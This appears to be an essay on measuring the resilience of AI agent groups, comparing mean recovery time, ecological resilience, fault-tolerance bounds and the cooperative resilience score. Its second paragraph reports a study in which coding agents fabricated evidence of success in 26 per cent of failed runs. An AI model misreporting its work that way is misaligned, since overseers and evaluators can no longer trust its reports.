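A mean recovery time can mislead because it normally covers only the recoveries that took place. In *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents*, Bholani (2026) compared several ways for an agent to cope when its tools fail. A fixed workflow switched to a prewritten fallback in about 10 milliseconds, while ReAct, in which the language model reasons about every step, needed 1 to 2.5 seconds. But in 3 of 19 scenarios, tools failed in combinations for which the workflow had no fallback, so it skipped the missing step and finished without reporting an error. In one case, a customer received a refund but no message about it. ReAct completed all 19 scenarios, yet an average over completed recoveries would make the workflow look at least a hundred times better. Bholani used mock tools and a mock language model, so the times are only estimates,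 but the flaw in the average doesn't depend on them.

Runs by real agents have the same problem. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,794 runs by single coding agents that used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Of the 610 runs that succeeded, 71 per cent had recovered from at least one error, and a successful recovery took a median of five steps. That median leaves out the 1,184 runs that failed, nearly two-thirds of the total.

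Detection also often came too late. In half of the failed runs, the decisive error had occurred by step 7 and the run was past saving by about step 12, meaning that the annotators saw no correct recovery after that point. The median first visible sign of trouble came only at about step 16. Recovery time measured from detection would therefore often start after the chance to recover had gone. In 26 per cent of failed runs, the agent also fabricated evidence of success, so an evaluator who relied on the agents' own reports would count those runs as recoveries.

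Permanent failures also undermine Or's lower bound, because his proof assumes a finite mean recovery time. Suppose a team works for an hour on average between faults and normally recovers in six seconds. The ratio promises an uptime of at least 99.8 per cent. If one fault in a hundred is permanent, the team will on average stop for good after about 100 hours of work. If an operator notices each permanent failure and restarts the team after ten hours, the mean recovery time becomes

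0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × 36,000 ≈ 366 seconds,

and uptime falls to about 91 per cent. The median, which Or's procedure uses, would still be six seconds.

Defenders of recovery time can reply that this is a fault in the averaging, which statisticians know how to correct. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a study ends before every patient has relapsed. If a patient has not relapsed by the last follow-up, researchers know only that the time to relapse is longer than that, and they call it *right-censored*. *Clinicians' Interpretation and Preferences for Survival Data Visualisation* (2025) explains the usual remedy, the *Kaplan–Meier estimate*, a step-shaped curve that shows the probability that an event, such as a patient's relapse or an AI team's recovery, has not yet happened.

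Suppose an evaluator disturbs ten runs and watches each for up to 200 steps. Four recover at step 20, a computer crash cuts another short at step 30, two more recover at step 50, and three are still disturbed at the end. The estimated share of runs still disturbed falls to 0.6 at step 20. At step 50, two of the five runs still under observation recover, so the estimate falls to 0.6 × 3/5 = 0.36 and stays there. The six completed recoveries average 30 steps, but the area under the curve of this estimate up to step 200 is 20 + 30 × 0.6 + 150 × 0.36 = 92 steps. This area is the *restricted mean*, which *Limited Follow Up Overlap in Causal Survival Analysis* (2026) defines as the average of the time to the event or a fixed horizon, whichever is shorter.

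An evaluator should treat a run that has certainly failed differently from one they merely stopped watching. If the last tree in the orchard dies at step 40, the evaluator should keep counting that run as unrecovered until step 200. Censoring it at step 40 would mean assuming that it had the same chance of recovering later as the other unrecovered runs.

The evaluator must still decide how much a failure should weigh. *Performance Indicator Parametrization* (2018), from COSEAL, a research group that studies how to choose between algorithms, describes two programs that each make ten attempts at a problem with a time limit of 1. Program X succeeds eight times, taking 0.8 per success, and program Y succeeds twice, taking 0.2 per success. A common rule in that field counts every failure as ten times the limit.

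| | Program X | Program Y |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Mean of successful runs | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Mean if a failure counts as 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Mean if a failure counts as 10 | 2.64 | 8.04 |

Depending on the measure, Y looks four times as fast as X, equally good, or three times worse. The restricted mean, in the third row, treats a failure as no worse than a success at the last moment. This may suit a task with a deadline, but not one where failure does lasting damage. Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, make the same choice for engineered systems. If a repair restores a system fully, their score is 1 minus the share of the remaining mission time that the repair took. A system still down when the mission ends scores zero. X and Y would again tie on this score, at 0.16.

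Even a complete average may be too unstable to guide decisions. Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report for Google, uses simulations and statistical analysis to argue that mean time to recovery is poorly suited to making decisions or tracking trends in production incidents. This weakens Fox's claim that operators can simply determine it from experience. Deliberate tests avoid part of the problem, because an evaluator can repeat the same fault as often as necessary. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends such tests, with a declared list of faults and stated operating conditions, because recovery depends on the workload, the timing of the fault and the lasting effects of earlier failures.

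Such tests can include permanent failures from the start. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) injects a fault into 20 per cent of an agent's calls to tools and other services. Each fault allows up to three recovery attempts, which succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three fail in 10.5 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so about 2 per cent of all calls fail permanently. An agent that makes 30 calls has a 47 per cent chance of at least one such failure, although the pauses between attempts last only a fraction of a second.

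Counting the failed runs keeps recovery time usable as a standard, but it also measures part of ecological resilience. In the example with ten runs, the curve levels off at 0.36, so the estimated chance of returning within the test is 0.64. If 200 steps are enough to tell recovery from collapse, this chance is the system's basin stability for that disturbance. Every run received a shock of the same size, so the result doesn't show how much larger the disturbance could be before most runs failed.

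## The case for judging by persistence of function

Holling based his case for ecological resilience on managed ecosystems that grew fragile while their yields held steady, and he explained how the steady yields made them fragile.

### How steady yields can make a system fragile

The semi-arid grasslands of eastern and southern Africa contain two groups of grasses. One has deep roots and withstands both grazing and drought. The other is more productive, but it keeps more of its mass in leaves above ground, so it suffers more in a drought, and grazing animals prefer it. Under natural conditions, wild herbivores grazed the land in intense bursts with periods of recovery between them. The productive grasses spread during the recovery periods and lost ground to the deep-rooted grasses during the bursts, so neither group could crowd out the other.

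Cattle ranchers replaced the bursts with constant moderate grazing. This gave the productive grasses a permanent advantage, and the deep-rooted grasses declined, along with the soil and water they protected. The land yielded more in the short term. But a drought that the old grassland could have absorbed can turn such a ranch into shrubland, and the change may be practically irreversible because the soil has changed too. Holling wrote that ecological resilience falls in these cases "even though engineering resilience might be great".

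The spruce budworm forests of eastern Canada, Holling's 1973 example of healthy instability, also showed how steadiness can be harmful. From the 1950s, forest managers in New Brunswick sprayed insecticide from aircraft to suppress outbreaks. Fewer trees died, and the pulp industry built more mills. But the insects persisted at moderate levels, and the partly protected foliage became more uniform over large areas, so the forest could support a worse outbreak than any before. Managers had to be increasingly vigilant, while oil prices and public pressure made spraying more expensive.

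The main crisis, in the late 1970s, was a shortage of wood rather than a record outbreak. A forest inventory showed that the existing mills would run short of trees because of past harvests and persistent insect damage to mature stands. A new law then changed how the province licensed and managed its forests. The episode supports Holling's claim that steady control can hide a decline, but it did not test his prediction of a worse outbreak.

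Salmon hatcheries on the west coast of North America followed a similar course. They made catches larger and more predictable, which attracted investment and more fishing. The extra fishing wiped out many of the less productive wild stocks, and the industry came to depend on a few hatchery stocks whose productivity then began to fall.

The same thing could happen to a group of AI agents only if something in or around the group adapted to calm conditions. A policy with fixed weights can't adapt, but agents that keep learning from recent experience might lose responses they no longer use, as the grassland lost its deep-rooted grasses. People might also come to rely on a service that operators keep running with frequent restarts, as the mills relied on spraying. In both cases, recovery times would look excellent until a disturbance that a restart could not fix.

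These ecological cases had all gone wrong, so they show how steadiness can cause fragility but not how often it does. Holling himself looked for counterexamples.

### Why warm-blooded animals are not fragile

Birds and mammals keep their body temperature within a narrow band, close to the temperature that would kill them. This takes about ten times as much metabolic energy as cold-blooded animals use. By the reasoning in the cattle ranch example, birds and mammals should be fragile, yet they have been very successful.

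Holling collected data on the range of internal temperatures that different animals can survive. The range is about 40 °C in cold-blooded land animals, which experience the full swings of the weather. It is about 30 °C in cold-blooded water animals, whose surroundings vary less, and about 20 °C in birds and mammals. He concluded that reducing variability inevitably reduces resilience in the part of the system under regulation. "Inevitably" is too strong for a comparison of three groups that differ in many other ways. But his measure suits his argument, because he looked at how far the temperature can move before the animal dies rather than how soon it returns to normal.

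Holling gave two reasons why birds and mammals flourish anyway. The first is that they regulate their temperature in five different ways, from evaporating water to generating heat. None is especially efficient, but they work over somewhat different, overlapping ranges of conditions. The second is that the animal makes up for what it loses internally, because a steady body temperature lets it stay active in heat and cold and live in places closed to cold-blooded animals. He compared this to high-performance aircraft, which engineers design to fly at the edge of instability.

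Holling found similar overlap in the Canadian forest, where 35 species of insect-eating birds influence the timing of budworm outbreaks. Some eat modest numbers of larvae over a wide range of larval densities, while others eat many but only within a narrow range. Their combined effect stays fairly consistent even when individual species fluctuate widely. Holling and his collaborators called this *functional diversity*. He likened it to an investor's portfolio and contrasted it with the redundancy of engineered devices, where an identical spare tends to fail under the same conditions as the original.

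The lesson for designers is therefore to control a system in several different ways, not to give up control. An AI team might combine an automatic restart, a simple fallback program, a human reviewer and an agent that runs on a different model. Each would fail in different circumstances, so together they could absorb more kinds of disturbance than four copies of the best one.

### Latitude, resistance and precariousness

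In *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems*, Walker, Holling and colleagues (2004) refined the concept of resilience, defining it as the capacity to absorb disturbance and reorganize "so as to still retain essentially the same function, structure, identity, and feedbacks". They wrote that speed of return is related to one aspect of resilience but cannot be the measure of it, because it misses some of the ways a system may fail to keep its essential functions.

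They divided resilience into four parts that an evaluator can consider separately. *Latitude* is the most a system can change before it loses the ability to recover. *Resistance* is how hard the system is to change. *Precariousness* is how close the system currently is to a threshold. *Panarchy* is the influence of larger and smaller scales, such as the effect of a market crash on a single farm.

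In the orchard example, the apple tree's latitude is the range from twelve apples down to three. Faster picking lowers the steady state towards the threshold, so the tree becomes more precarious, but its latitude stays the same. A net that caught half the apples a storm would otherwise knock down would add resistance without changing latitude or precariousness.

Each part suggests a different remedy. Walker and colleagues describe lakes that have turned murky because phosphorus from farms feeds algae. Managers can bind the phosphorus in the water chemically, which moves the lake back towards its clear state but doesn't change the thresholds. Farmers can also use less phosphorus, which enlarges the basin of the clear state. Similarly, an operator can delete a corrupted note from a team's shared memory to move the team back towards its working state, or change the rules for what agents may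 write there to enlarge the basin of that state.

The division also helps explain how birds and mammals survive with body temperatures very close to their limit: a hundred million years of selection have given them strong resistance. Fisheries and farms have had much less time to develop such safeguards, so Walker and colleagues expect them to cross thresholds more often. Groups of AI agents have an even shorter history, so their designers can't assume that a system running close to its limit has enough resistance to avoid crossing it.

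### Keeping the function by changing the regime

A system can keep its function and lose its feedbacks, which makes the 2004 definition hard to apply as a single test. After decades of cattle ranching in southeastern Zimbabwe, the land had become worse for livestock and the terms of trade had declined. After a severe drought in the early 1980s, many separate ranches became a few wildlife conservancies, which removed the cattle and fences and managed the land collectively for tourism and hunting. Whether the function persisted depends on how it is defined, since beef production collapsed but the land still provided a living because the old regime ended. Walker and colleagues call the capacity for such a change *transformability* and distinguish it from resilience.

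Conversely, equal division can end while the regime persists, as when every tree in the orchard survives but one agent takes all the apples.

In *Urban traffic resilience control*, Gao, She and colleagues (2024) design for a change of regime. Traffic signal control is a standard task for cooperative learning agents, although the controllers here follow fixed equations. The model divides a city into two regions, with figures based on downtown San Francisco. In each region, the number of trips completed per hour rises with the number of vehicles until the region holds half as many vehicles as in a complete jam, then falls to zero at the jam.

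The uncongested steady state has 481 vehicles in the first region and 926 in the second. If a disturbance changes these numbers to 500 and 2,800 and the signals stay fixed, the second region jams completely within about 22 seconds of simulated time. An earlier controller brings traffic back to the original steady state. The new controllers instead bring it to a different steady state that is easier to reach.

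| | Return to the original state | Move to the alternative state |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in the two regions | 481 and 926 | 850 and 2,274 |
| Time to settle | 42 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Trips lost before settling | 24,568 | 4,031 |
| Trips completed per hour afterwards | 123,900 | 132,600 |
| Average time a vehicle spends in the second region | 50 seconds | 131 seconds |

The last row is the number of vehicles in the region divided by the number that leave per hour. It shows how much the judgement depends on the choice of function. The alternative state completes 7 per cent more trips, but a vehicle takes more than two and a half times as long to get through the second region. An evaluator who required at least 120,000 trips per hour would accept both states, while one who required vehicles to pass through the second region within a minute would accept only the original.

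The comparison of lost trips also overstates the new controllers' advantage. Gao and colleagues count the shortfall from the maximum possible number of trips, but only until each system settles. The alternative state still falls short of that maximum by 17,441 trips per hour. Over the full 42 minutes, it therefore loses about 13,400 trips, which is a little over half of the earlier controller's loss rather than a sixth.

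Gao and colleagues define ecological resilience as the ability to absorb disturbances by shifting to another state. For Holling, such a shift meant that the disturbance had exceeded the system's resilience. Gao and colleagues' score also depends heavily on speed, because it adds up losses during recovery. Their design still shows how to judge persistence of function without requiring a particular regime. The evaluator sets a minimum level of function and looks for the largest disturbance after which the system gets back above that level, whatever state it ends up in.

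### How many faults a group can absorb

In *A synergistic future for AI and ecology* (2023), Han, Varshney and colleagues argued that AI should learn resilience from ecosystems. They wrote that AI systems lacked it and sometimes failed because they generalized poorly to new contexts. They attributed the resilience of ecosystems to roles that are redundant and depend on context. They suggested that AI researchers borrow feedback loops, redundant pathways and *satisficing*, or settling for a good enough result instead of the best one.

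Han and colleagues offer a research proposal, with no experiment showing that such designs work. It mostly concerns individual models given unfamiliar data, not groups of agents. They define resilience as the capacity to resist or recover from disturbance, so their proposal supports Holling's remedy of functional diversity more clearly than his choice of measure.

Computer scientists had a measure of the size of a tolerable disturbance long before this. Suppose ten machines must agree on one value, such as the winner of an auction. Some of them may be faulty in any way at all, and may for example report different winners to different machines. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that *n* machines can guarantee agreement despite *f* such faults only if

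*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1,

unless messages carry signatures that faulty machines cannot forge. Ten machines can therefore tolerate three faults. An eleventh and a twelfth machine would not raise that number, because four faults require thirteen.

The reason is easiest to see when messages can be delayed, so that nobody can tell a slow machine from a silent one. If three of the ten machines may be faulty, a machine can wait for only seven reports, counting its own, because the other three may never come. Any two sets of seven share at least four machines. At most three of those are faulty, so at least one is honest, and it will not confirm two different winners. If four machines may be faulty, a machine can wait for only six reports. Two sets of six may share only two machines, and both could be faulty, so the two sets could confirm different winners.

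The limit depends on the kind of fault. If faulty machines stop and never send false reports, two sets need only one member in common, and ten machines can tolerate four faults. In either case the number measures how large a disturbance the group can tolerate, not how quickly it recovers, so a group that agrees within a second and one that takes an hour can both tolerate three faults.

The formula gives the best result that any procedure can achieve, and language-model agents that merely talk to one another may do worse. One faulty agent might also persuade honest ones to repeat its error, which would make them effectively faulty too.

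Agents may also fail together. If each of ten agents fails independently on one task in ten, more than three fail at once on about 1.3 per cent of tasks. If all ten always fail on the same tenth of tasks, as copies of one model might, the figure is 10 per cent. The agents are equally reliable in both groups, so the difference comes entirely from diversity.

### How often ecosystems have a second stable state

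The case for ecological resilience is weaker if most systems have only one stable state. Ecologists have looked for second states in nature for decades and still disagree about how common they are.

Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) concluded that field observations can only provide hints and that answering the question requires experiments and models. A sudden shift might be an ordinary response to a sudden change in conditions, or one phase of a long cycle. The northern Pacific, for example, seemed to have undergone regime shifts, but longer records suggest they are part of a regular cycle.

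Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, reviewed only experiments. They counted a state as stable if it lasted long enough for every individual in it to be replaced at least once. Of the 35 experiments they found, 21 were conclusive and 14 were inconclusive, mostly because they were too short.

| | Second stable state found | None found | Inconclusive |
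|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Field | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 13 | 8 | 14 |

If second states were equally common in the laboratory and the field, a difference this large in favour of the laboratory would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. The cause of the difference is unclear. Schröder and colleagues mention that laboratory communities are often artificial and that constant conditions may allow second states that natural variation would prevent. Field experiments are also harder to carry out, so they may miss states that exist.

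In the experiments closest to Holling's measure, researchers disturb a system and observe whether it recovers. Eight of these experiments were conclusive, and the system recovered in five. One of the three exceptions involved arctic salt marshes damaged by heavy goose grazing, which probably failed to recover because plants there need soil conditions that other plants maintain.

A negative result applies only to the conditions tested. For example, if Dai and colleagues had tested their yeast only at low dilution, they would have missed its second outcome, extinction. Schröder and colleagues concluded that second stable states are possible but not the rule, and that researchers have to test each system separately.

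The broadest challenge came from Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2020), in *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge*. They combined 36 meta-analyses covering more than 4,600 measured effects of pressures such as warming and pollution on natural communities. If thresholds were common, effects should have jumped once the pressure passed a certain level. In 23 of the 36, they found that the size of the effect changed with the strength of the pressure, but they rarely found a threshold. They argued that researchers should stop generally expecting to find one.

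However, their data could have concealed real thresholds. In their own simulations, even modest variation in responses made an existing threshold undetectable. If ten ponds each collapse suddenly, but at ten different levels of pollution, their average condition falls in ten small steps, which look like a gradual decline once measurement error blurs them. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* likewise attributes the negative result to a low signal-to-noise ratio. The study is therefore strong evidence against using one general threshold to manage many different places, but weak evidence about whether any particular place has one.

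Shallow lakes are a harder case for believers in regime shifts, because a lake turning from clear to murky is their standard example. In 2023, Thomas Davidson and colleagues examined 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the northeastern United States. They first simulated lakes with and without two stable states to see how the data would differ. The real lakes resembled the simulated lakes without two stable states. Over periods of more than three years, the amount of algae rose roughly in proportion to the nutrients in the water.

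*Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* replies that such data may be only a partial test. The theory concerns the nutrients that flow into a lake from outside, but researchers often have measurements only of the concentration in the water, which also depends on what happens inside the lake. If the concentration rises when a lake turns murky, a sudden shift in both could look like a smooth relationship between them. This objection is reasonable and explains why a second state might have escaped notice, but it is not evidence that one exists.

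Supporters can also point to the Regime Shifts Database at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, which contains more than 3,500 case studies of over 30 types of shift. It shows that researchers have reported many shifts in many kinds of system. But because it includes only cases for which researchers have proposed a clear feedback mechanism, it can't show what share of systems have a second regime.

None of these frequencies is a reliable guide for groups of AI agents. With simulated agents, as with laboratory cultures, experimenters can hold conditions constant and repeat a run many times, which makes second states easier to detect but not more likely to exist. The structure of the group may matter more. According to the 2025 review, simple models of contagion respond smoothly to changing conditions, but adding networks or groups can produce hysteresis. In models of dryland and forest, by contrast,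 adding space can smooth out a sudden shift.

In idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), Hillebrand also warned that people who wait for a clear tipping point may overlook small changes that add up until a damaged ecosystem seems normal. An evaluator who tested AI agents only for collapse could make the same mistake, for example by passing a team that loses a tenth of its output after every shock.

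The evaluator can avoid this by measuring how much function remains after disturbances of increasing size. If function drops suddenly at some size, almost any minimum level gives the same estimate of the largest tolerable disturbance. If function declines gradually, the estimate depends on the minimum chosen. For example, a group that loses 1 per cent of its harvest for every 1 per cent of apples removed can tolerate losing 10 per cent of the apples if it must keep 90 per cent of its harvest, and 50 per cent of them if it must keep only half.

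## The cooperative resilience score, which tries to measure both

An evaluator who cares about both speed and persistence can report two numbers for each group, but some researchers prefer a single number that covers both. This lets them rank any two groups and gives them one quantity to maximize when training agents to be resilient. The most developed proposal is the *cooperative resilience score*, which Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues introduced in 2024 and used in two later studies.

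The definition of cooperative resilience covers five abilities: anticipating, preparing, resisting, recovering and transforming. Disturbances vary at random in timing and size, so each score applies to one *scenario*, a particular set of disturbances at particular times.

### From five abilities to one number

The calculation has four stages. First, the evaluator chooses several variables that describe the group's welfare, each defined so that higher values are better. For the orchard, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used the number of apples per agent, the number of living trees per agent, and indices of how equally the agents share the harvest and how often they eat. The evaluator records each variable in runs with the disturbance, which gives the *performance curve* *P*(*t*), and in runs without it, which gives the *reference curve* *R*(*t*). The reference curve may itself be far from ideal.

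The second stage gives each variable a score for each disturbance. Let *t_i* be the time of the disturbance, *t_f* the time when the variable reaches its lowest point, and *t_r* the end of the observation, which is either the next disturbance or the end of the run. The *failure profile* *F* is total performance divided by total reference on the way down:

*F* = ∫ *P*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *R*(*t*) d*t*, from *t_i* to *t_f*.

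The *recovery profile* *G* is the same ratio from the lowest point onwards:

*G* = ∫ *P*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *R*(*t*) d*t*, from *t_f* to *t_r*.

Both equal 1 if the disturbance makes no difference. Write Δ*t_f* for the time from the disturbance to the lowest point and Δ*t_r* for the time from there to the end. The score is then

*J* = (*t_i* + *F* Δ*t_f* + *G* Δ*t_r*) / (*t_i* + Δ*t_f* + Δ*t_r*).

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues took this formula from a 2014 paper by B. M. Ayyub on systems exposed to several kinds of hazard.

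The third stage applies only if there is more than one disturbance. If a variable scores *J*₁ after one disturbance and *J*₂ after the next, the combined score is

(*J*₁ + *J*₂)/2 × (1 + *J*₂ − *J*₁),

cut off at 0 and 1. The first factor is the average, and the second adds a bonus for improvement or a penalty for decline. The evaluator repeats the step for later disturbances.

In the fourth stage, the evaluator combines the variables with a *harmonic mean*, which is the number of variables divided by the sum of their 1/*J* values. This mean gives extra weight to low values. If three variables score 1 and the fourth scores 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.78 but the harmonic mean is 4/13, or 0.31. A group whose trees die therefore can't make up for it with a perfect score on equality.

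In this calculation, only resisting and recovering have their own terms, *F* and *G*. "Transform" is represented by the bonus for improvement, which is narrower than the transformability of Walker and colleagues, the capacity to move to a new regime when the old one no longer works. Anticipating and preparing affect the score only if they lead to better performance after the disturbance.

### The formula tested by hand

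When the reference curve is flat, *F* Δ*t_f* and *G* Δ*t_r* add up the share of normal performance that the group keeps at each step. *J* is then the average share over the whole run, with every step before the disturbance counted as 100%.

| What happens to the variable | Disturbance at step | Last step | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls steadily to zero over 100 steps and stays there | 500 | 1,000 | 0.55 |
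| The same | 100 | 600 | 0.25 |
| Falls steadily to zero over 100 steps, then climbs steadily back to normal over 400 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.75 |
| Drops to half at once and stays there | 500 | 1,000 | 0.75 |
| Drops to zero for 250 steps, then returns to normal at once | 500 | 1,000 | 0.75 |

In the first row, *F* = 0.5 and *G* = 0, so *J* = (500 + 50 + 0)/1,000. The second row has the same permanent collapse, watched for the same 500 steps, but the disturbance comes earlier. The smaller *t_i* alone cuts the score by more than half. Counting the time before a disturbance may make sense for a bridge, if a better design postpones the first failure, but in an experiment the evaluator decides when to disturb the group. A group that collapses permanently after a disturbance at step 900 would score 0.68, while one that recovers fully after a disturbance at step 100 would score only 0.58.

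Leaving out *t_i* removes the problem, because the permanent collapse then scores 0.1 and the steady climb 0.5 no matter when the disturbance comes. If every group faces a single disturbance at the same time, including *t_i* does not change how the groups rank on any one variable, but it narrows the gaps between their scores, here from 0.4 to 0.2. It also weakens the harmonic mean's penalty for one low score. With three variables at 1 and the fourth in permanent collapse, the overall score is 0.83 if *t_i* is 500 and 0.31 without *t_i*.

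The last three rows are a more serious problem, because no change to *t_i* would separate them. The group that climbs steadily back from zero to its old regime has *G* = 0.5, and so does the group stuck at half its yield, which may have entered a new regime. An evaluator who wants quick recovery would prefer the group that returns to normal after 250 steps, and one who wants function never to fall below 40 per cent would prefer the group stuck at half. All three get the same score because it measures how much function the group lost in total, rather than return time or distance from a threshold.

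Total loss is reasonable to measure, and it avoids a flaw in mean recovery time, which normally leaves out runs that never recover. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues' score counts those runs like any others. If a harvest lost today matters as much as one lost tomorrow, total loss may be what the evaluator cares about. But the loss depends on when the evaluator stops measuring. The group stuck at half keeps losing after step 1,000, while the two recovered groups lose nothing more.

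### The bonus for improvement

The third stage has a stranger consequence, which appears after multiplying out the brackets. The combined score for two disturbances equals

[*J*₁(1 − *J*₁) + *J*₂(1 + *J*₂)]/2.

The first disturbance contributes *J*₁(1 − *J*₁), which is largest when *J*₁ is 0.5 and zero for both total failure and a perfect response. When *J*₁ is above 0.5, handling the first disturbance better therefore lowers the combined score.

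| First disturbance, *J*₁ | Second disturbance, *J*₂ | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

Two groups that score 0.8 on the second response get the same combined score, even if one failed completely on the first and the other was perfect. If the second response is perfect, the combined score is 1 whatever happened before.

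Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues sensibly aimed to reward groups that learn from disturbances. An evaluator could pursue that aim without this side effect by reporting the average and the trend separately.

### How the later papers write the profiles

The studies from December 2025 and 2026 define the profiles differently. They divide performance by reference at each moment and then integrate the result:

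*F* = ∫ *P*(*t*)/*R*(*t*) d*t*, from *t_i* to *t_f*,

and likewise for *G*. They still multiply each profile by its duration, as in the original formula. That can't be right as written. In an undisturbed run, *P*/*R* is always 1, so *F* equals Δ*t_f* and *G* equals Δ*t_r*. With the times from the first row of the table, *J* would be

(500 + 100² + 400²)/1,000 = 170.5,

although both papers state that a run matching the reference scores 1. Dividing each profile by its duration restores the intended value. The published scores are mostly below 1, so the calculations presumably included this division. In slides from November 2025, Chacón Chamorro (2025), in *Resiliencia en sistemas multiagentes y la experiencia de un doctorado*, still used the ratio of integrals, so the change may be only a slip in notation.

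Even with the division, the two versions differ when the reference changes over time. Suppose an undisturbed orchard holds ten apples for the first half of a period and two for the second, while the disturbed one holds five and then two. The original version divides 7 by 12 and gives 0.58. The later version averages 0.5 and 1 and gives 0.75. The later version is also undefined if the undisturbed group eats its last apple, because it would then divide by zero.

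### Trained policies against GPT-4 agents

The 2024 study compared GPT-4 agents, which had no training in the orchard game, with policies trained using *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues removed each apple with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and did this once, twice or three times in a run. Chacón Chamorro gives the scores.

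| Disturbances | PPO, 0.3 | PPO, 0.5 | PPO, 0.7 | GPT-4, 0.3 | GPT-4, 0.5 | GPT-4, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Two | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Three | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.29 |

The trained PPO agents score 0.89 on average and the GPT-4 agents 0.54. The GPT-4 agents harvested quickly and often lost every tree after a disturbance. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the PPO agents' training, which exposed them to many different numbers of apples.

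A table like this is more informative about ecological resilience than any single score in it, because the shocks get larger from left to right. With two disturbances, the GPT-4 agents' score falls from 0.73 to 0.24 when the probability of removal rises from 0.3 to 0.5, which could mean the group crossed a threshold. But with one disturbance, the same agents did best after the largest shock. The scores come from curves averaged over only five runs, so chance may explain both results.

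Chance may also explain why the PPO agents scored higher after three small disturbances (0.97) than after two (0.85). Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues see this as a sign of transformation, the bonus for coping better with later shocks. However, a trained policy does not normally keep learning during a test, and the timing of the disturbances could produce part of the increase. The first two disturbances came at steps 50 and 250, and the third at step 400. If *t_i* is the step number and the evaluator combines the scores in order, a group that drops to half its reference performance at step 50 and stays there until step 1,000 scores 0.63 with two disturbances and 0.66 with three. Its score rises without any learning because later disturbances have a larger *t_i*.

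In a second experiment, two greedy bots joined the group for a short, medium or long stay. The PPO agents scored 0.86, 0.65 and 0.52, and the GPT-4 agents 0.91, 0.77 and 0.62, which reversed the ranking from the first experiment. After the bots left, the supply of apples kept shrinking at the same pace in some of the PPO runs, while in some of the GPT-4 runs it moved back towards its reference course. The reversal fits the finding in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that resilience to one kind of disturbance doesn't carry over to another. The most useful result is that neither kind of agent was better in general, which an average over both experiments would have hidden.

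### Humans against GPT-4 agents

The December 2025 study put human players in the same orchard as GPT-4 agents and tested each with and without communication. The humans played by remote desktop and, like the agents, saw only the part of the orchard near them. Those who could communicate sent ten-second voice messages. In addition to the sudden losses of apples, a greedy bot harvested throughout every run. Each group played the nine scenarios in order from mildest to harshest.

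Human groups scored higher than GPT-4 groups, and their scores hardly fell as the disturbances grew. Communication helped the human groups only slightly. Without communication, the GPT-4 agents' scores fell sharply as the scenarios became harder, even though the agents carried lessons from one scenario to the next. With communication, their scores stayed high in several intermediate scenarios and fell steeply only when the shocks were both frequent and large.

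Humans and GPT-4 agents used their messages mostly to share information about the orchard. Humans asked more questions, while GPT-4 agents more often described their own plans. Both groups rarely proposed a joint strategy or tried to settle an agreement, so the GPT-4 agents' improvement did not depend on many explicit promises.

The humans also left more apples and trees, while equality and access to food were similar. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that the humans avoided taking a tree's last apple. They then gave human groups a harder game with slower regrowth and 1,000 steps, four times as many as before. They did not run it with GPT-4 agents, because those groups had used up the orchard within 250 steps. The humans finished with about a quarter of the apples but about 60 per cent of the trees. Those who could communicate scored above 0.79 in every scenario. The surviving trees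 are the clearest evidence that the humans' cooperation persisted, because lost trees do not grow back.

The score is harder to interpret in this study because the reference changed. In 2024, each group's reference was its own undisturbed behaviour. To compare groups fairly, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues instead took the median over time of each group's average curve and used the median of those four values as a constant reference for every group. Suppose this common reference is 20 apples. A group that normally keeps 40 and drops to 20 after a shock counts as unharmed, although it has lost half, while a group that normally keeps ten and loses none counts as having lost half. The humans' higher scores may therefore be due partly to managing the orchard better in general, and only partly to coping better with shocks.

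The result is also weak evidence about current models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the model was already old when the study appeared and is now over three and a half years old. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that its weaknesses may extend to other agents built on planning, reflection and memory, but a study of one model can't show that. The order of the scenarios also makes the human score harder to interpret, because practice and difficulty increased together. A steady score could mean that the players were resilient from the start or that they learned just fast enough to offset harder conditions.

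### Training agents for a high score

A single number is most useful when an algorithm has to improve it. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) used the score to design rewards in *Learning Reward Functions for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier title of their paper on incentive structures. They recorded 500 runs in which two agents moved at random around a tree with 16 apples and lost some of the apples halfway through. They ranked the runs by score and looked for a reward function that gave higher-ranked runs a higher total reward. Finding a reward that fits observed behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. They then trained new agents with PPO on this reward, either alone or combined with the usual reward for eating apples.

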